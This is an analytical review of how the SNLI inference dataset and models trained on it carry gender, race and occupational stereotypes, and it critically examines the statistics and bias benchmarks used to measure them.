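| Other pairs whose hypothesis has "man" | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| All pairs with "man" in either sentence | 310 | 330 | 360 |
| All hypotheses with "man" | 210 | 180 | 160 |

In this example, "man" leans towards contradiction when counted by pair, but towards entailment when counted by hypothesis, the only text a hypothesis-only model sees. It leans towards entailment in hypotheses because the writers of true captions often kept the word when the original caption contained it. The published lists show that contradiction writers were especially likely to introduce "man" or "woman" when the original caption had not used that word, but they don't show which way "man" leans in hypotheses overall.

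The z-scores also don't show how large the imbalance is. "Nobody" and "man" are on the same list, and 99% of the pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions, but a common word like "man" needs only a slight imbalance to get a high z-score. If a word appears in 100,000 pairs, a z-score of 30 requires only about 38% of them to be contradictions, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Trained models pick up the associations on these lists, taken as a group. Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of RoBERTa on SNLI. The models were more accurate on test pairs that had the usual label for one of the listed words than on pairs that had a different label, a difference that chance would almost never produce (p below 10⁻¹⁶). But the test pooled more than a hundred words, including "sleeping" and "nobody", so it can't show whether "man" or "woman" had any effect.

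Poliak and colleagues reported label shares for a few gender words in a related dataset, Multiple Premise Entailment, which also uses Flickr30k captions. Its hypotheses are simplified captions of either the photo the premises describe or a different one, so nobody wrote them to fit a label. Contradictions made up 55% of the 80 hypotheses with "woman", 56% of the 34 with "men" and 67% of the 21 with "boy". No label makes up more than about 42% of the test set. Compared with that rate, the share for "woman" has a z-score of only about 2.3, and their hypothesis-only model did no better than always giving the most common label. If these words are in fact tied to contradiction, one explanation is that a caption about a woman, taken from another photo, often conflicts with captions about a man. Gender words could then signal contradiction even if no writer swapped them on purpose.

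In the SNLI lists, "man" and "woman" are associated with the same label, as are "husband" and "wife", and "mother" and "father". A cue like that would make a model more likely to give "The man ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel" the same label, whether the premise was about a nurse or an accountant. The model could be wrong about both sentences, but this would not be a stereotype, because a stereotype requires treating them differently.

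### What writers added for women and for men

To find stereotypes, Rudinger and colleagues chose premise words for groups of people using the types of discrimination recognised by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which include sex, age, race, national origin, religion and disability. For each query word, such as "women" or "Asian", the procedure was as follows:

1. Count how often each hypothesis word occurs opposite a premise containing the query.
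2. Discard words that occur with the query fewer than five times.
3. Rank the remaining words by PMI, and keep the top five or ten.
4. Test whether each association could be due to chance.

They did this for SNLI as a whole and then for each label separately.

The fourth step is a likelihood-ratio test. It asks how much better the counts fit a model in which the two words may be related than a model in which they are independent. Let x be 1 if the query is in the premise and 0 if not, let y be the same for the hypothesis word, and let C(x, y) be the number of pairs of each kind. Then

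Λ = ∏ [P(x) × P(y)]^C(x, y) / ∏ P(x, y)^C(x, y)

where each product runs over the four combinations of x and y. The original paper has sums in place of these products, a slip that Rudinger and May correct in the notes to their code, which used the right formula. If the words are independent, −2 log Λ exceeds 10.8 only about once in a thousand tries.

In the earlier invented example, "nurse" and "she" occur together 30 times instead of 10. This makes −2 log Λ about 31, and the probability of a value that high by chance is roughly 2 in 100 million.

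To limit false alarms, Rudinger and colleagues applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 10,000 tests and a 1% error rate, the smallest must be below 0.01/10,000, the next below 0.01/9,999, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests to at most 1%.

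In SNLI as a whole, the top word for "woman" was "hairdresser", which passed the test. "Receptionist" was also in the top five but did not pass. For "women", the top five included "actresses", "husbands" and "gossip", all of which passed. None of the top five words for "man" passed.

The next table lists the top ten words for "women" and "men" under each label, leaving out words that restate the query, such as "ladies" and "guys".

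| Label | Premise word | Passed the test | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | women | scarves, smile | affection, dressing, chat |
| Entailment | men | cowboys, workers, computers | guitars, remove, dock, boxers |
| Neutral | women | actresses, gossip, gossiping, husbands, nuns, bridesmaids | strippers, purses |
| Neutral | men | engineers, thieves, reminisce | supervisors, lumberjacks, roofers, contractors, groomsmen, homosexual |
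| Contradiction | women | bikinis, dresses, men | towels, politics, discussing |
| Contradiction | men | motel | gossip, wives, surfboards, caps, sailors, floors, helmets |

Rudinger and colleagues saw several stereotypes here. The words associated with women concerned their looks, talkativeness, relationships with men and jobs such as hairdressing, while those associated with men concerned physical labour and technical work. The words for children were similarly stereotyped, with cheerleaders, gymnasts and dolls for girls, and fighting and sports leagues for boys.

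The evidence for occupations is weaker than the table suggests. "Actresses" and "nuns" are women by definition, so their link with "women" comes partly from the meaning of the words. "Supervisors", a striking entry for men, did not pass the test. The clearest examples that did pass, among jobs anyone can hold, are "hairdresser" for "woman" and "engineers" for "men".

Proebsting and Poliak repeated the analysis on about a quarter of SNLI, requiring at least three co-occurrences and ignoring hypothesis words already in the caption. Neither "gossip" nor "engineers" made their top five for neutral pairs, but "husband" did for "woman", and "businessmen", "workers" and "construction" did for "men", all statistically significant. The general pattern therefore replicated better than the individual words. Because they used the same dataset, the repeat analysis is a check on the method but doesn't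 provide independent evidence about how people write.

They also counted the words that occurred together within a single hypothesis. "Woman" was associated with "makeup", "mascara" and "knitting", and "men" with "compete" and "suits". A model could learn these associations without reading a premise, so removing the cues that link hypotheses to labels would not necessarily remove the associations.

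A single word can be linked to both a label and a gender. "Husband" is among the words that most strongly indicate the neutral label, and writers tended to add it when the caption mentioned a woman.

### Why neutral hypotheses look the most stereotyped

Rudinger and colleagues found gender stereotypes under all three labels, but those under the neutral label seemed to them especially strong. They suggest this is because the instructions for neutral hypotheses left the most room for invention. If the premise only mentions some men, the writer has to draw on ideas about what men are likely to be doing.

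This explanation is sensible and fits the table above, where nine words passed the test for neutral, five for entailment and four for contradiction. But other features of the data could also contribute. Neutral hypotheses are longer, so they have more room for details of any kind. Restatements such as "females" and "woman" also take up some of the top ten places for entailment, leaving fewer for other words. Rudinger and colleagues did not measure stereotyping separately from these effects.

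A stereotype also affects a model differently in a neutral pair than in an entailment pair. Suppose a caption mentions men looking at a building, and a worker writes that the engineers are inspecting it. The guess may be stereotyped, but the neutral label correctly marks it as a guess. Training on this pair should make a model less likely to infer that men are engineers, whereas labelling the same pair entailment would train the model to make that inference.

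Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that neutral stereotypes could in principle be harmless for this reason, but they worry that a model might treat anything neutral as equally likely to be true or false. That may do little damage when the hypothesis is about someone's hobby, but it is a serious slur to give even a fifty-fifty chance that a group of worshippers are terrorists.

### Swapping gender or race to write a false caption

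Rudinger and colleagues' tests support the idea that workers wrote false captions by swapping gender words. In contradictions, the association between "girls" and "boys" passed the strictest test in both directions, and the association between "women" in the premise and "men" in the hypothesis also passed. Proebsting and Poliak found the same pattern in their recount, where the top contradiction word was "girl" for "boy" and "male" for "female".

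Workers did the same with race and nationality. The five words that Rudinger and colleagues found most associated with "African American" included "Asian", "white" and "Caucasian". They attribute this largely to workers replacing one race with another to write contradictions. In the recount, "American", "white" and "black" were the top contradiction words for "Asian". Most of the other results for race were uninformative words such as "is" and "the".

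A high PMI between "girls" and "boys" therefore isn't a sign of stereotyping. The writer has only used the fact that one word excludes the other, and a model that learns to label such pairs as contradictions has learned something correct. But swaps do affect the label cues. Each one puts "man" or "woman" into a false caption when the original caption didn't contain that word, and such pairs would put both words on Serrano and colleagues' contradiction list.

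It is unclear how common swaps are. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), a study of gender in word representations, describes the fraction of SNLI that tests gender relations between the two sentences as "very tiny". This is consistent with the PMI results, since a word pair can be strongly associated and still rare.

### Openly derogatory hypotheses

Some workers wrote hypotheses that contain slurs, insults or hostile stereotypes, and Rudinger and colleagues reproduce six of them. Given a caption about an African American man looking at meat outside a building, one worker wrote a false caption about a Black man in jail. Another worker read about an adult in red boots with a purse and wrote, as something that might be true, that this was a prostitute looking for clients. Others insulted a woman for her shorts and used demeaning words for disabled people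 and for a man dressed as a woman.

Two of the six are entailments, three are neutral and one is a contradiction, so the problem isn't limited to neutral hypotheses, where writers are invited to guess. In the entailments, the writer restated what the caption described but used a degrading word for it. The NLI label can be correct in such a case, so checking only the labels would miss the sentence.

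Rudinger and colleagues suggest that anonymity, prejudice or ignorance of a word's effect could explain these sentences. One of their reviewers thought that some people writing contradictions might have been trying to make them outrageous as well as false. Nobody tested these explanations. The examples show that the dataset contains such hypotheses, but they were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how many it contains.

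### Did the stereotypes come from the captions?

Rudinger and colleagues distinguish caption bias, which was already in the premises because they came from Flickr30k photo captions, from elicitation bias, which arose when workers wrote hypotheses. They count both the caption writers' word choices and the selection of photos as caption bias, since a collection with few photos of female builders will have few captions about them.

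The instructions for Flickr30k's caption writers included "Do not make unfounded assumptions about what is occurring". Van Miltenburg's *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016) shows that the writers often made such assumptions anyway. One photo shows a young woman and a bald man with his arms crossed. Only one of its five captions keeps to what is visible. Three describe a boss or manager talking to an employee, and two of those make the woman the employee. An SNLI worker who received one of these three captions, without the photo, would have started from the caption writer's stereotype.

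Van Miltenburg sorted such guesses into six kinds, including guesses about people's jobs and relationships. Caption writers described older people with children as parents, small children as siblings, and a man in a workshop as a graphic designer. SNLI's workers later added similar details to write neutral hypotheses. The examples come from browsing the dataset, so they don't show how often caption writers guessed, or whether they guessed differently about men and women.

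Van Miltenburg made a rough count of how often caption writers mentioned race, using all the photos whose captions contained the word "baby". They mentioned the baby's race in about 1% of the 504 photos of white babies, compared with about 5% for Asian babies (3 of 66) and 11% for Black babies (4 of 36). Earlier research on language had found that people similarly mention gender when it doesn't match expectations, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse". If caption writers did the same, "surgeon" on its own in an SNLI premise would more often refer to a man, but van Miltenburg did not test this.

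In *Talking about other people*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) later sorted thousands of Flickr30k's labels for people, all ending in a word such as "woman" or "boy", into 20 categories, including attractiveness, weight, occupation and social group. Caption writers thus judged strangers in photos in many ways. The taxonomy doesn't compare how often each category was used for men and for women, so it doesn't show whether caption writers described them differently.

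Rudinger and colleagues tried to isolate elicitation bias by measuring associations between a premise word and a hypothesis word. The workers saw only the caption, so the photo could not have influenced them directly, but the rest of the caption could have. Suppose captions about men mention hard hats more often than captions about women. Workers might then write "engineers" because of the hats, and would have done the same for women wearing them, but PMI would still show a link between "men" and "engineers".

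Rudinger and May's code can exclude hypothesis words that already appear in the premise, such as "bikinis" when the caption also says "bikinis". This doesn't exclude "bikinis" when the caption says "swimsuits", or "engineers" when the caption only mentions hard hats.

The labels give some indication of where a stereotype came from. If an entailed hypothesis says that men are using computers, the caption probably described computers or something close to them, so the association probably comes from the captions or the photos. A neutral hypothesis must contain something that the caption doesn't establish, so its writer is more likely to have supplied the stereotype. This suggests that "computers" and "workers" in the entailment row are weak evidence of elicitation bias, and that "gossip" and "engineers" in the neutral rows are better evidence.

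A direct test would be to have new workers write hypotheses for pairs of captions that differ only in the gender word. If "engineers" appeared more often for men than for women, the difference would come from the writers. SNLI wasn't collected that way, so its word counts don't allow this comparison.

### How much can the word lists show?

The lists show that SNLI contains some stereotyped associations that are too strong to be due to chance under the test's assumptions. They don't show how much of the dataset is stereotyped, because a top-ten list always has ten words, however weak the associations are, and the published tables don't give the number of pairs each association is based on.

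PMI also favours rare words. If "woman" is in a tenth of all premises, a word used in only five hypotheses, all paired with premises containing "woman", gets a PMI of log 10, or 2.3, the highest possible. A word used in 1,000 hypotheses, 300 of them paired with such premises, gets only log 3, or 1.1. But the common word appears in 200 more of these pairs than expected by chance, while the rare word appears in only about four more. The published results show clear signs of this problem, as the top five words for "girl" include "piata", "Cindy" and the misspelling "gril", and those for "man" include "tatooes".

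The significance test removes many such words, but it assumes that sentence pairs are independent, which isn't true in SNLI. Each photo has about five captions, and each caption has at least three hypotheses, so one unusual photo can produce 15 related pairs. Each worker also wrote well over 200 hypotheses on average. In contradictions, the word most strongly associated with "girls" is "sking", which passed the strictest test. This misspelling seems more likely to come from one or two workers reusing the same false caption than from a widespread idea about girls. The same could be true of some words that look like stereotypes.

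The findings also depend on which words Rudinger and colleagues chose to query. To save space, they published only a selection of the lists that showed harmful stereotypes. The code and the full set of queries are public, but a reader can't judge from the paper alone how many other queries produced nothing of interest. It also takes interpretation to decide that "smile" reflects an expectation of emotional labour, or that "computers" reflects a view of men as technical. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiences and biases influenced the analysis.

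Some of these weaknesses could hide stereotypes as well as exaggerate them. For example, counting "hairdresser" and "hairdressers" separately splits the evidence between two words, and either may then fall below the minimum of five. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the results for race, religion and age may be weaker because the data are sparse, and that gender may stand out because it is more visible in photos.

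For occupations, the most important gap in these counts is that they cover only one direction. They start with a gender word in the premise and find occupations in the hypothesis, while the example of the accountant who ate a bagel has the occupation in the premise and the gender in the hypothesis. Workers who add "engineers" to a caption about men might also add "men" to a caption about engineers, but these counts don't establish that.

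*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) gives an example in which the hypothesis specifies a gender that the premise doesn't mention. In the premise, a wrestler jumps off the ring to hit a competitor, and the hypothesis is that two men are competing in a wrestling match. The correct label is neutral, but the NLI model under study predicted entailment.

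## Do trained models infer a person's gender from an occupation?

The word counts show what crowd workers wrote in SNLI, but not what a model learns from it. To test what models learn, Dev and colleagues gave trained NLI models many pairs like the one about the accountant and the bagel. Each pair has an occupation in the premise and a gender word in the hypothesis, and the correct label is neutral.

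For the premise "The driver owns a cabinet", one model trained on SNLI gave these probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet. | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet. | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

A model's answer is the label with the highest probability, so this model labeled "the man" as following from "the driver" and "the woman" as ruled out by it.

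### Two million pairs with the same right answer

Researchers had previously looked for stereotypes mainly in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. They measured, for example, whether the embedding of an occupation was closer to that of "he" or "she". Dev and colleagues saw two problems with this. An NLI model transforms the embeddings several times before answering, so the distance between two words may not predict the answer. Also, models such as BERT compute a new embedding for a word in every sentence, so there is no single distance between "driver" and "man". Counting wrong inferences works for any model, however it represents words.

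Dev and colleagues filled the template "The [subject] [verb] a/an [object]" with 164 occupations, from accountant to zoologist, and six gender words: man, woman, guy, girl, gentleman and lady. They had 27 verbs and 184 objects, and used only some of the combinations, such as "ate a bagel" and "crashed a car". Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, followed the same pairing rules and got 1,968 combinations. This gives

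1,968 × 164 × 6 = 1,936,512

sentence pairs, the size of the published test set, although Dev and colleagues describe it as over two million.

They summarised a model's answers with three scores:

- Net neutral is the average probability that the model gives to the neutral label.
- Fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable label.
- The threshold score, T:τ, is the share of pairs for which the probability of neutral is above τ. Dev and colleagues set τ at 0.5 and 0.7.

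A model that was certain of neutral every time would score 1 on all three measures, so a higher score means fewer wrong inferences. The same model can still get very different scores on each. A model that gave neutral a probability of 0.4 and the other two labels 0.3 each on every pair would have a fraction neutral of 1, a net neutral of 0.4 and a score of 0 at both thresholds.

Dev and colleagues trained three NLI models on SNLI, one each with GloVe, ELMo and BERT embeddings. GloVe represents a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence, while ELMo and BERT change the numbers depending on the sentence.

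| Embedding | Net neutral | Fraction neutral | T:0.5 | T:0.7 | Accuracy on SNLI's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.114 | 87.0% |
| ELMo | 0.417 | 0.391 | 0.303 | 0.063 | 88.4% |
| BERT | 0.421 | 0.397 | 0.374 | 0.209 | 90.2% |

All three models gave the wrong label to about 60% of the pairs. BERT was the most accurate on SNLI and most often predicted neutral with high confidence, but it labeled almost the same fraction of pairs neutral as the other two models did.

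The GloVe model's most extreme errors look like gender stereotypes. It gave a probability of 0.98 that "The banker spoke to a crew" entails "The man spoke to a crew", and the same probability that a nurse who can afford a wagon is a lady. It gave a probability of 0.99 that a sentence about a secretary budgeting for a laptop contradicts the same sentence about a gentleman. But these are the worst cases among nearly two million pairs, so they don't show what a typical error looks like.

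### Are these stereotypes or ordinary mistakes?

All three scores depend only on the neutral label, so a model that assumed nurses were men would score as badly as one that assumed they were women. So would a model that was bad at NLI in general. Dev and colleagues anticipated the objection that their examples are just model errors, and gave two reasons to reject it.

The models get nearly 90% of SNLI's test pairs right but label fewer than 40% of the occupation-gender pairs neutral. This shows that something about the occupation-gender pairs causes errors, but the cause may not be gender. The two sentences in each pair share every word except the subject, and a large overlap can itself make a model less likely to choose neutral. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a sample of MNLI pairs whose sentences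 shared more than 80% of their words. The three labels were equally common in the sample, but the model labelled 43% of the pairs entailment and only 21% neutral.

Dev and colleagues' other reason comes from a test in which they removed a randomly chosen direction from the embeddings. If the wrong answers were random errors, this small random change might alter many of them. They report that it made little difference, which is true for GloVe, whose fraction neutral went from 0.394 to 0.405, but not for BERT, whose fraction neutral fell from 0.397 to 0.296 when they removed the direction before fine-tuning.

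Removing the direction that separates "he" from "she" in GloVe embeddings raised the fraction of neutral answers to 0.519. Gender information therefore contributed to some of the wrong answers, though nearly half of all answers were still wrong without it.

Gender can affect the answers even when the premise has no occupation. Dawkins tested a GloVe model trained on SNLI with the premise "A person prepared a meal". For "He prepared a meal", the model gave entailment a probability of 0.93. For "She prepared a meal", the most likely label was neutral, at 0.69. Dawkins's explanation is that the model treats male as the default and female as extra information about a person. This gender bias doesn't depend on occupation, and it could account for part of the 0.497 probability that the driver is a man. To show an occupational stereotype, a test has to keep the gender word the same and find that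 the answer changes with the occupation.

*Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model treats the two genders alike. On a smaller version of the test with 10,824 pairs, BERT answered neutral 38% of the time and gave the male and female versions of a pair the same label only 9.8% of the time. These figures imply that BERT answered neutral for one gender but not the other at least 56% of the time, since the two versions averaged 0.76 neutral answers between them and both could have been neutral at most 9.8% of the time.

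Dawkins and colleagues multiply the two rates to get a fairness score, which is about 0.04 for BERT. A model that always answered contradiction would correctly score 0, because it would never be right. But a model that treated everyone as a man, whatever their job, would also score badly, so this score can't isolate occupational stereotypes either.

A high fraction of neutral answers can also be misleading. *MABEL* (2022) describes an experiment that kept BERT fixed and trained only a single layer on top of it on SNLI. Accuracy on the occupation pairs started high but fell noticeably as training continued. A model that has barely begun to learn the task may answer neutral for reasons unrelated to fairness.

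### How much depends on the wording?

The test has nearly two million pairs but only one sentence template. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the template in three ways and tested RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI. With the original wording, the model answered neutral 11.4 percentage points less often for female hypotheses than for male ones. With a passive sentence, such as "A bagel was bought by an accountant", it answered neutral 17.5 points more often for female hypotheses. Results from the original template therefore can't show which gender receives more wrong inferences in general. A model could still have occupational stereotypes, linking nurses with women and mechanics with men in both versions.

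Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, made two other changes that should leave every label neutral. They either added a clause to both subjects ("The doctor, who came in the afternoon, bought a coat") or negated both verbs ("The doctor did not buy a bagel"). The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labelled neutral.

| Model | Original | Added clause | Negated verb |
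|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.3% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| ALBERT | 44.8% | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| ELMo | 41.6% | 40.4% | 13.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on WANLI | 16.8% | 15.7% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI | 15.3% | 30.3% | 20.0% |

When Selvam and colleagues negated the verbs, the fraction of pairs that the ELMo model labelled neutral fell from 41.6% to 13.4%, from well above RoBERTa-base to well below it. Their introduction describes this drop as a reduction in measured bias, but it is an increase, because a lower fraction means more wrong inferences. They also drew random samples containing a tenth of the occupations. The scores of ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and ELMo overlapped so much across samples that their ranking depended on which occupations were included.

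In every version, each of the five models labelled fewer than two thirds of the pairs neutral. The finding that such models make many wrong inferences is therefore fairly robust for this kind of sentence. A ranking of models by their scores is much less reliable.

The formula used to calculate bias can also, by itself, make one model look more or less biased than another. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) applied the same idea to stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, again counting neutral as the unbiased answer. They tested whether a model was more likely to infer something derogatory from a premise such as "James is queer" than from "James is heterosexual". They turned the same label probabilities into a bias score in eight ways. One counts how often entailment is more probable for the first premise than for the second, and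 another counts how often its probability for the first premise exceeds 0.5. Only five of the 28 possible pairs of scores had an R² above 0.5, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other.

### Separating stereotyped errors from other errors

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, proposed a score that separates errors that follow a gender stereotype from errors that don't. A model follows the stereotype if it labels the pair "The nurse is playing tennis" and "The woman is playing tennis" as entailment, but not if it labels the pair as contradiction. Both answers are wrong, and both lower fraction neutral by the same amount. The method, NLI-CoAL ("considering all labels"), divides the test pairs into three sets.

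| Set | Premise | Hypothesis | Biased answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical | The nurse is playing tennis. | The woman is playing tennis. | Entailment |
| Anti-stereotypical | The nurse is playing tennis. | The man is playing tennis. | Contradiction |
| Non-stereotypical | The accountant is playing tennis. | The man is playing tennis. | Entailment or contradiction |

The score is the average rate of biased answers over the three sets:

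s = [e_p + c_a + (1 − n_n)] / 3

Here e_p is the share of pro-stereotypical pairs that the model labels entailment, c_a is the share of anti-stereotypical pairs that it labels contradiction, and n_n is the share of non-stereotypical pairs that it labels neutral. A score of 0 means that no answers are biased and 1 means that all are, so a higher score is worse.

For BERT-base fine-tuned on SNLI, the three shares were 0.821, 0.501 and 0.459. The score is

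s = [0.821 + 0.501 + (1 − 0.459)] / 3 = 1.863 / 3 = 0.621

Anantaprayoon and colleagues took their sentences from photo captions instead of a template. They chose captions that mention a man or a woman but not both, such as one about someone skiing alone. They replaced the word for the man or woman with an occupation to make the premise, and with "man" or "woman" to make the hypothesis. With 271 occupations, ten captions and two gender words, this made 5,420 English pairs. BERT-base labelled about 40% of them neutral, almost the same as the 0.397 that Dev and colleagues found for BERT with their template.

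The occupations were sorted using two ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016, both running from −1 (female) to +1 (male). One measures how far a word is gendered by definition, and the other how far it is gendered by stereotype. An occupation counts as stereotypical if its definition rating is between −0.5 and 0.5 but its stereotype rating is outside that range. All other occupations go into the non-stereotypical set.

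This rule puts "businessman" in the non-stereotypical set, presumably because its definition rating is too high for the other two. A model that predicts that "The businessman is playing tennis" entails "The man is playing tennis" is correct, but NLI-CoAL counts the answer as biased. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that the ratings may not match current stereotypes or those in non-English-speaking countries, although they use translations of the same occupations for Japanese and Chinese.

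### A test with controlled training data

To check their score, Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained models with known amounts of stereotyping. Half of each training set was pairs about non-stereotypical occupations, correctly labelled neutral, and the other half was pairs with deliberately wrong labels. In a share r of the wrongly labelled pairs, the labels followed the stereotype, for example that a nurse is a woman and not a man. In the rest, the labels were reversed. The researchers varied r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured how well each score tracked r.

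| Language | Correlation of NLI-CoAL with r | Correlation of the older score with r |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.999 | −0.263 |
| Japanese | 1.000 | none (the score never changed) |
| Chinese | 0.997 | −0.535 |

The older score here is one minus fraction neutral, so that higher means more biased for both.

These correlations follow almost entirely from the design, so they are less decisive than they look. A model that learned its training data perfectly would give the stereotyped answer on a share r of both the pro- and anti-stereotypical pairs, and answer neutral on all the non-stereotypical ones. Its NLI-CoAL score would be (r + r + 0)/3 = 2r/3, which rises linearly with r. The test set had 200 pairs of each type, so its older score would be 400/600, or two thirds, whatever the value of r. The older score's negative correlations come from tiny deviations from that constant.

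The experiment confirms that fraction neutral can't distinguish a stereotype from its opposite and that NLI-CoAL can. It doesn't show how well NLI-CoAL works on ordinary models, which make other kinds of error. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that the setup may not reflect real training data and that other measures might also get nearly perfect correlations in it.

### A model that always answers "contradiction"

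Nothing would have led the controlled models to make the error of favoring one label regardless of what the sentences mean. The table shows the NLI-CoAL score calculation for several imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | e_p | c_a | 1 − n_n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers contradiction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Always answers entailment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
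| Follows every stereotype, and answers neutral for other occupations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

A model that always answers contradiction, regardless of the sentences, gets the same NLI-CoAL score as one that follows every stereotype. It gets a full point on the anti-stereotypical set, where contradiction happens to be the biased answer, and another on the non-stereotypical set, where NLI-CoAL counts every wrong answer as biased. Fraction neutral has the same fault.

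A large Chinese version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the Chinese NLI dataset OCNLI, answered "contradiction" for at least 92% of the pairs in every set. Its score is (0.008 + 0.968 + 0.925)/3 = 0.634, higher than BERT-base's 0.621.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues noticed the large number of contradictions and called the Chinese results inconclusive. They suggest that the models hadn't learned enough about gender words, since OCNLI has fewer sentences containing them than the English and Japanese training sets. They also present the results as an advantage of their method, because the older score for this model was even higher, at 0.938. But the separate label counts revealed the problem, not the NLI-CoAL score.

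### Comparing the two stereotyped sets directly

A model that follows stereotypes will answer entailment more often in the pro-stereotypical set and contradiction more often in the anti-stereotypical set, while a model that just prefers one label will give that label about equally often in both. The next table gives these rates for the five English models, which were fine-tuned on SNLI, five Japanese models fine-tuned on a Japanese version of SNLI, and the Chinese model just described.

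| Model | Entailment: pro | Entailment: anti | Contradiction: pro | Contradiction: anti | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English DistilBERT | 84.0% | 6.1% | 8.1% | 63.8% | 0.725 |
| English BERT-large | 63.5% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 75.2% | 0.649 |
| English RoBERTa-large | 91.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 43.0% | 0.628 |
| English BERT-base | 82.1% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 50.1% | 0.621 |
| English RoBERTa-base | 48.3% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 57.9% | 0.464 |
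| Japanese RoBERTa (Waseda) | 57.8% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 61.0% | 0.563 |
| Japanese DistilBERT (Laboro) | 52.5% | 9.0% | 13.1% | 49.8% | 0.535 |
| Japanese BERT, by character (Tohoku) | 59.2% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 0.503 |
| Japanese BERT (Tohoku) | 37.8% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 41.3% | 0.360 |
| Japanese DistilBERT (Bandai) | 31.2% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 21.1% | 0.301 |
| Chinese RoBERTa-large | 0.8% | 0.2% | 94.3% | 96.8% | 0.634 |

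The differences between the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pairs are very large in English. BERT-base predicted entailment for 82.1% of the pro-stereotypical pairs and 4.2% of the anti-stereotypical ones. One Chinese model showed hardly any sign of stereotyping, since the frequency of each label differed by no more than three percentage points between the two sets. In the other three Chinese models, contradiction was slightly more common in the pro-stereotypical set, which is the opposite of what a stereotype would produce.

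This comparison also has a weakness, because 87 of the 100 stereotyped occupations are male and only 13 are female. As a result, 87% of the pro-stereotypical hypotheses contain "man" and 87% of the anti-stereotypical ones contain "woman". A model that treated everyone as a man, as in Dawkins's test with "a person", would label 87% of the pro-stereotypical pairs and 13% of the anti-stereotypical ones as entailment, regardless of occupation. If it also labelled every pair with "woman" in the hypothesis as contradiction, its NLI-CoAL score would be (0.87 + 0.87 + 1)/3 = 0.913, higher than any real model's.

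The published figures are enough to rule this out for the English models. Take BERT-base, with 1,000 pairs in each set:

1. The pro-stereotypical set has 870 pairs with a male occupation and "man", and 130 with a female occupation and "woman". BERT-base answered entailment for 821.
2. At most 130 of those 821 can be "woman" pairs. At least 691 of the 870 "man" pairs, or 79%, must therefore be among them.
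3. The anti-stereotypical set has 130 pairs with a female occupation and "man". BERT-base answered entailment for only 42 pairs in the whole set, so for at most 32% of these 130.

BERT-base thus inferred "man" from a male-typed occupation at least 79% of the time, and from a female-typed one at most 32% of the time. The gender word and the captions are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the occupations. The same calculation gives a gap in the same direction for all five English models.

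The evidence is less conclusive for Japanese. When the results for "woman" and contradiction are included, the figures show an effect of occupation for the Waseda model and both Tohoku models. For the Laboro and Bandai models, a general tendency to treat people as men could still explain the results. Publishing separate rates for male and female occupations would settle this.

Comparisons between languages are weaker still, because the captions, training data and models all differ. Among the Japanese models, the two with the highest scores were trained on text from across the web. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest that such text may contain more bias than Wikipedia, but they didn't test this by training otherwise identical models on each.

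All these tests treat gender as either male or female, leaving out non-binary people and hypotheses with the pronoun "they". Their sentence pairs differ only in the subject, which makes a word's effect easy to isolate but is unlike most text an NLI model would process in practice. Some captions also reveal gender in other ways. Anantaprayoon and colleagues give the example of a man with a white beard, and say such sentences remain difficult to filter out.

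### Do newer language models make the same inference?

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on sentence pairs modelled on those in NLI-CoAL. Each hypothesis contained the word "man", and each premise mentioned either a male-typed or a female-typed occupation.

| Occupation in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Female-typed | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

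Because the gender in the hypothesis doesn't vary, a general tendency to assume people are men can't explain the difference. Changing the type of occupation moved about 23% of the answers from entailment to contradiction, which is consistent with a stereotype. The model was also worse at answering neutral than BERT had been on the earlier tests.

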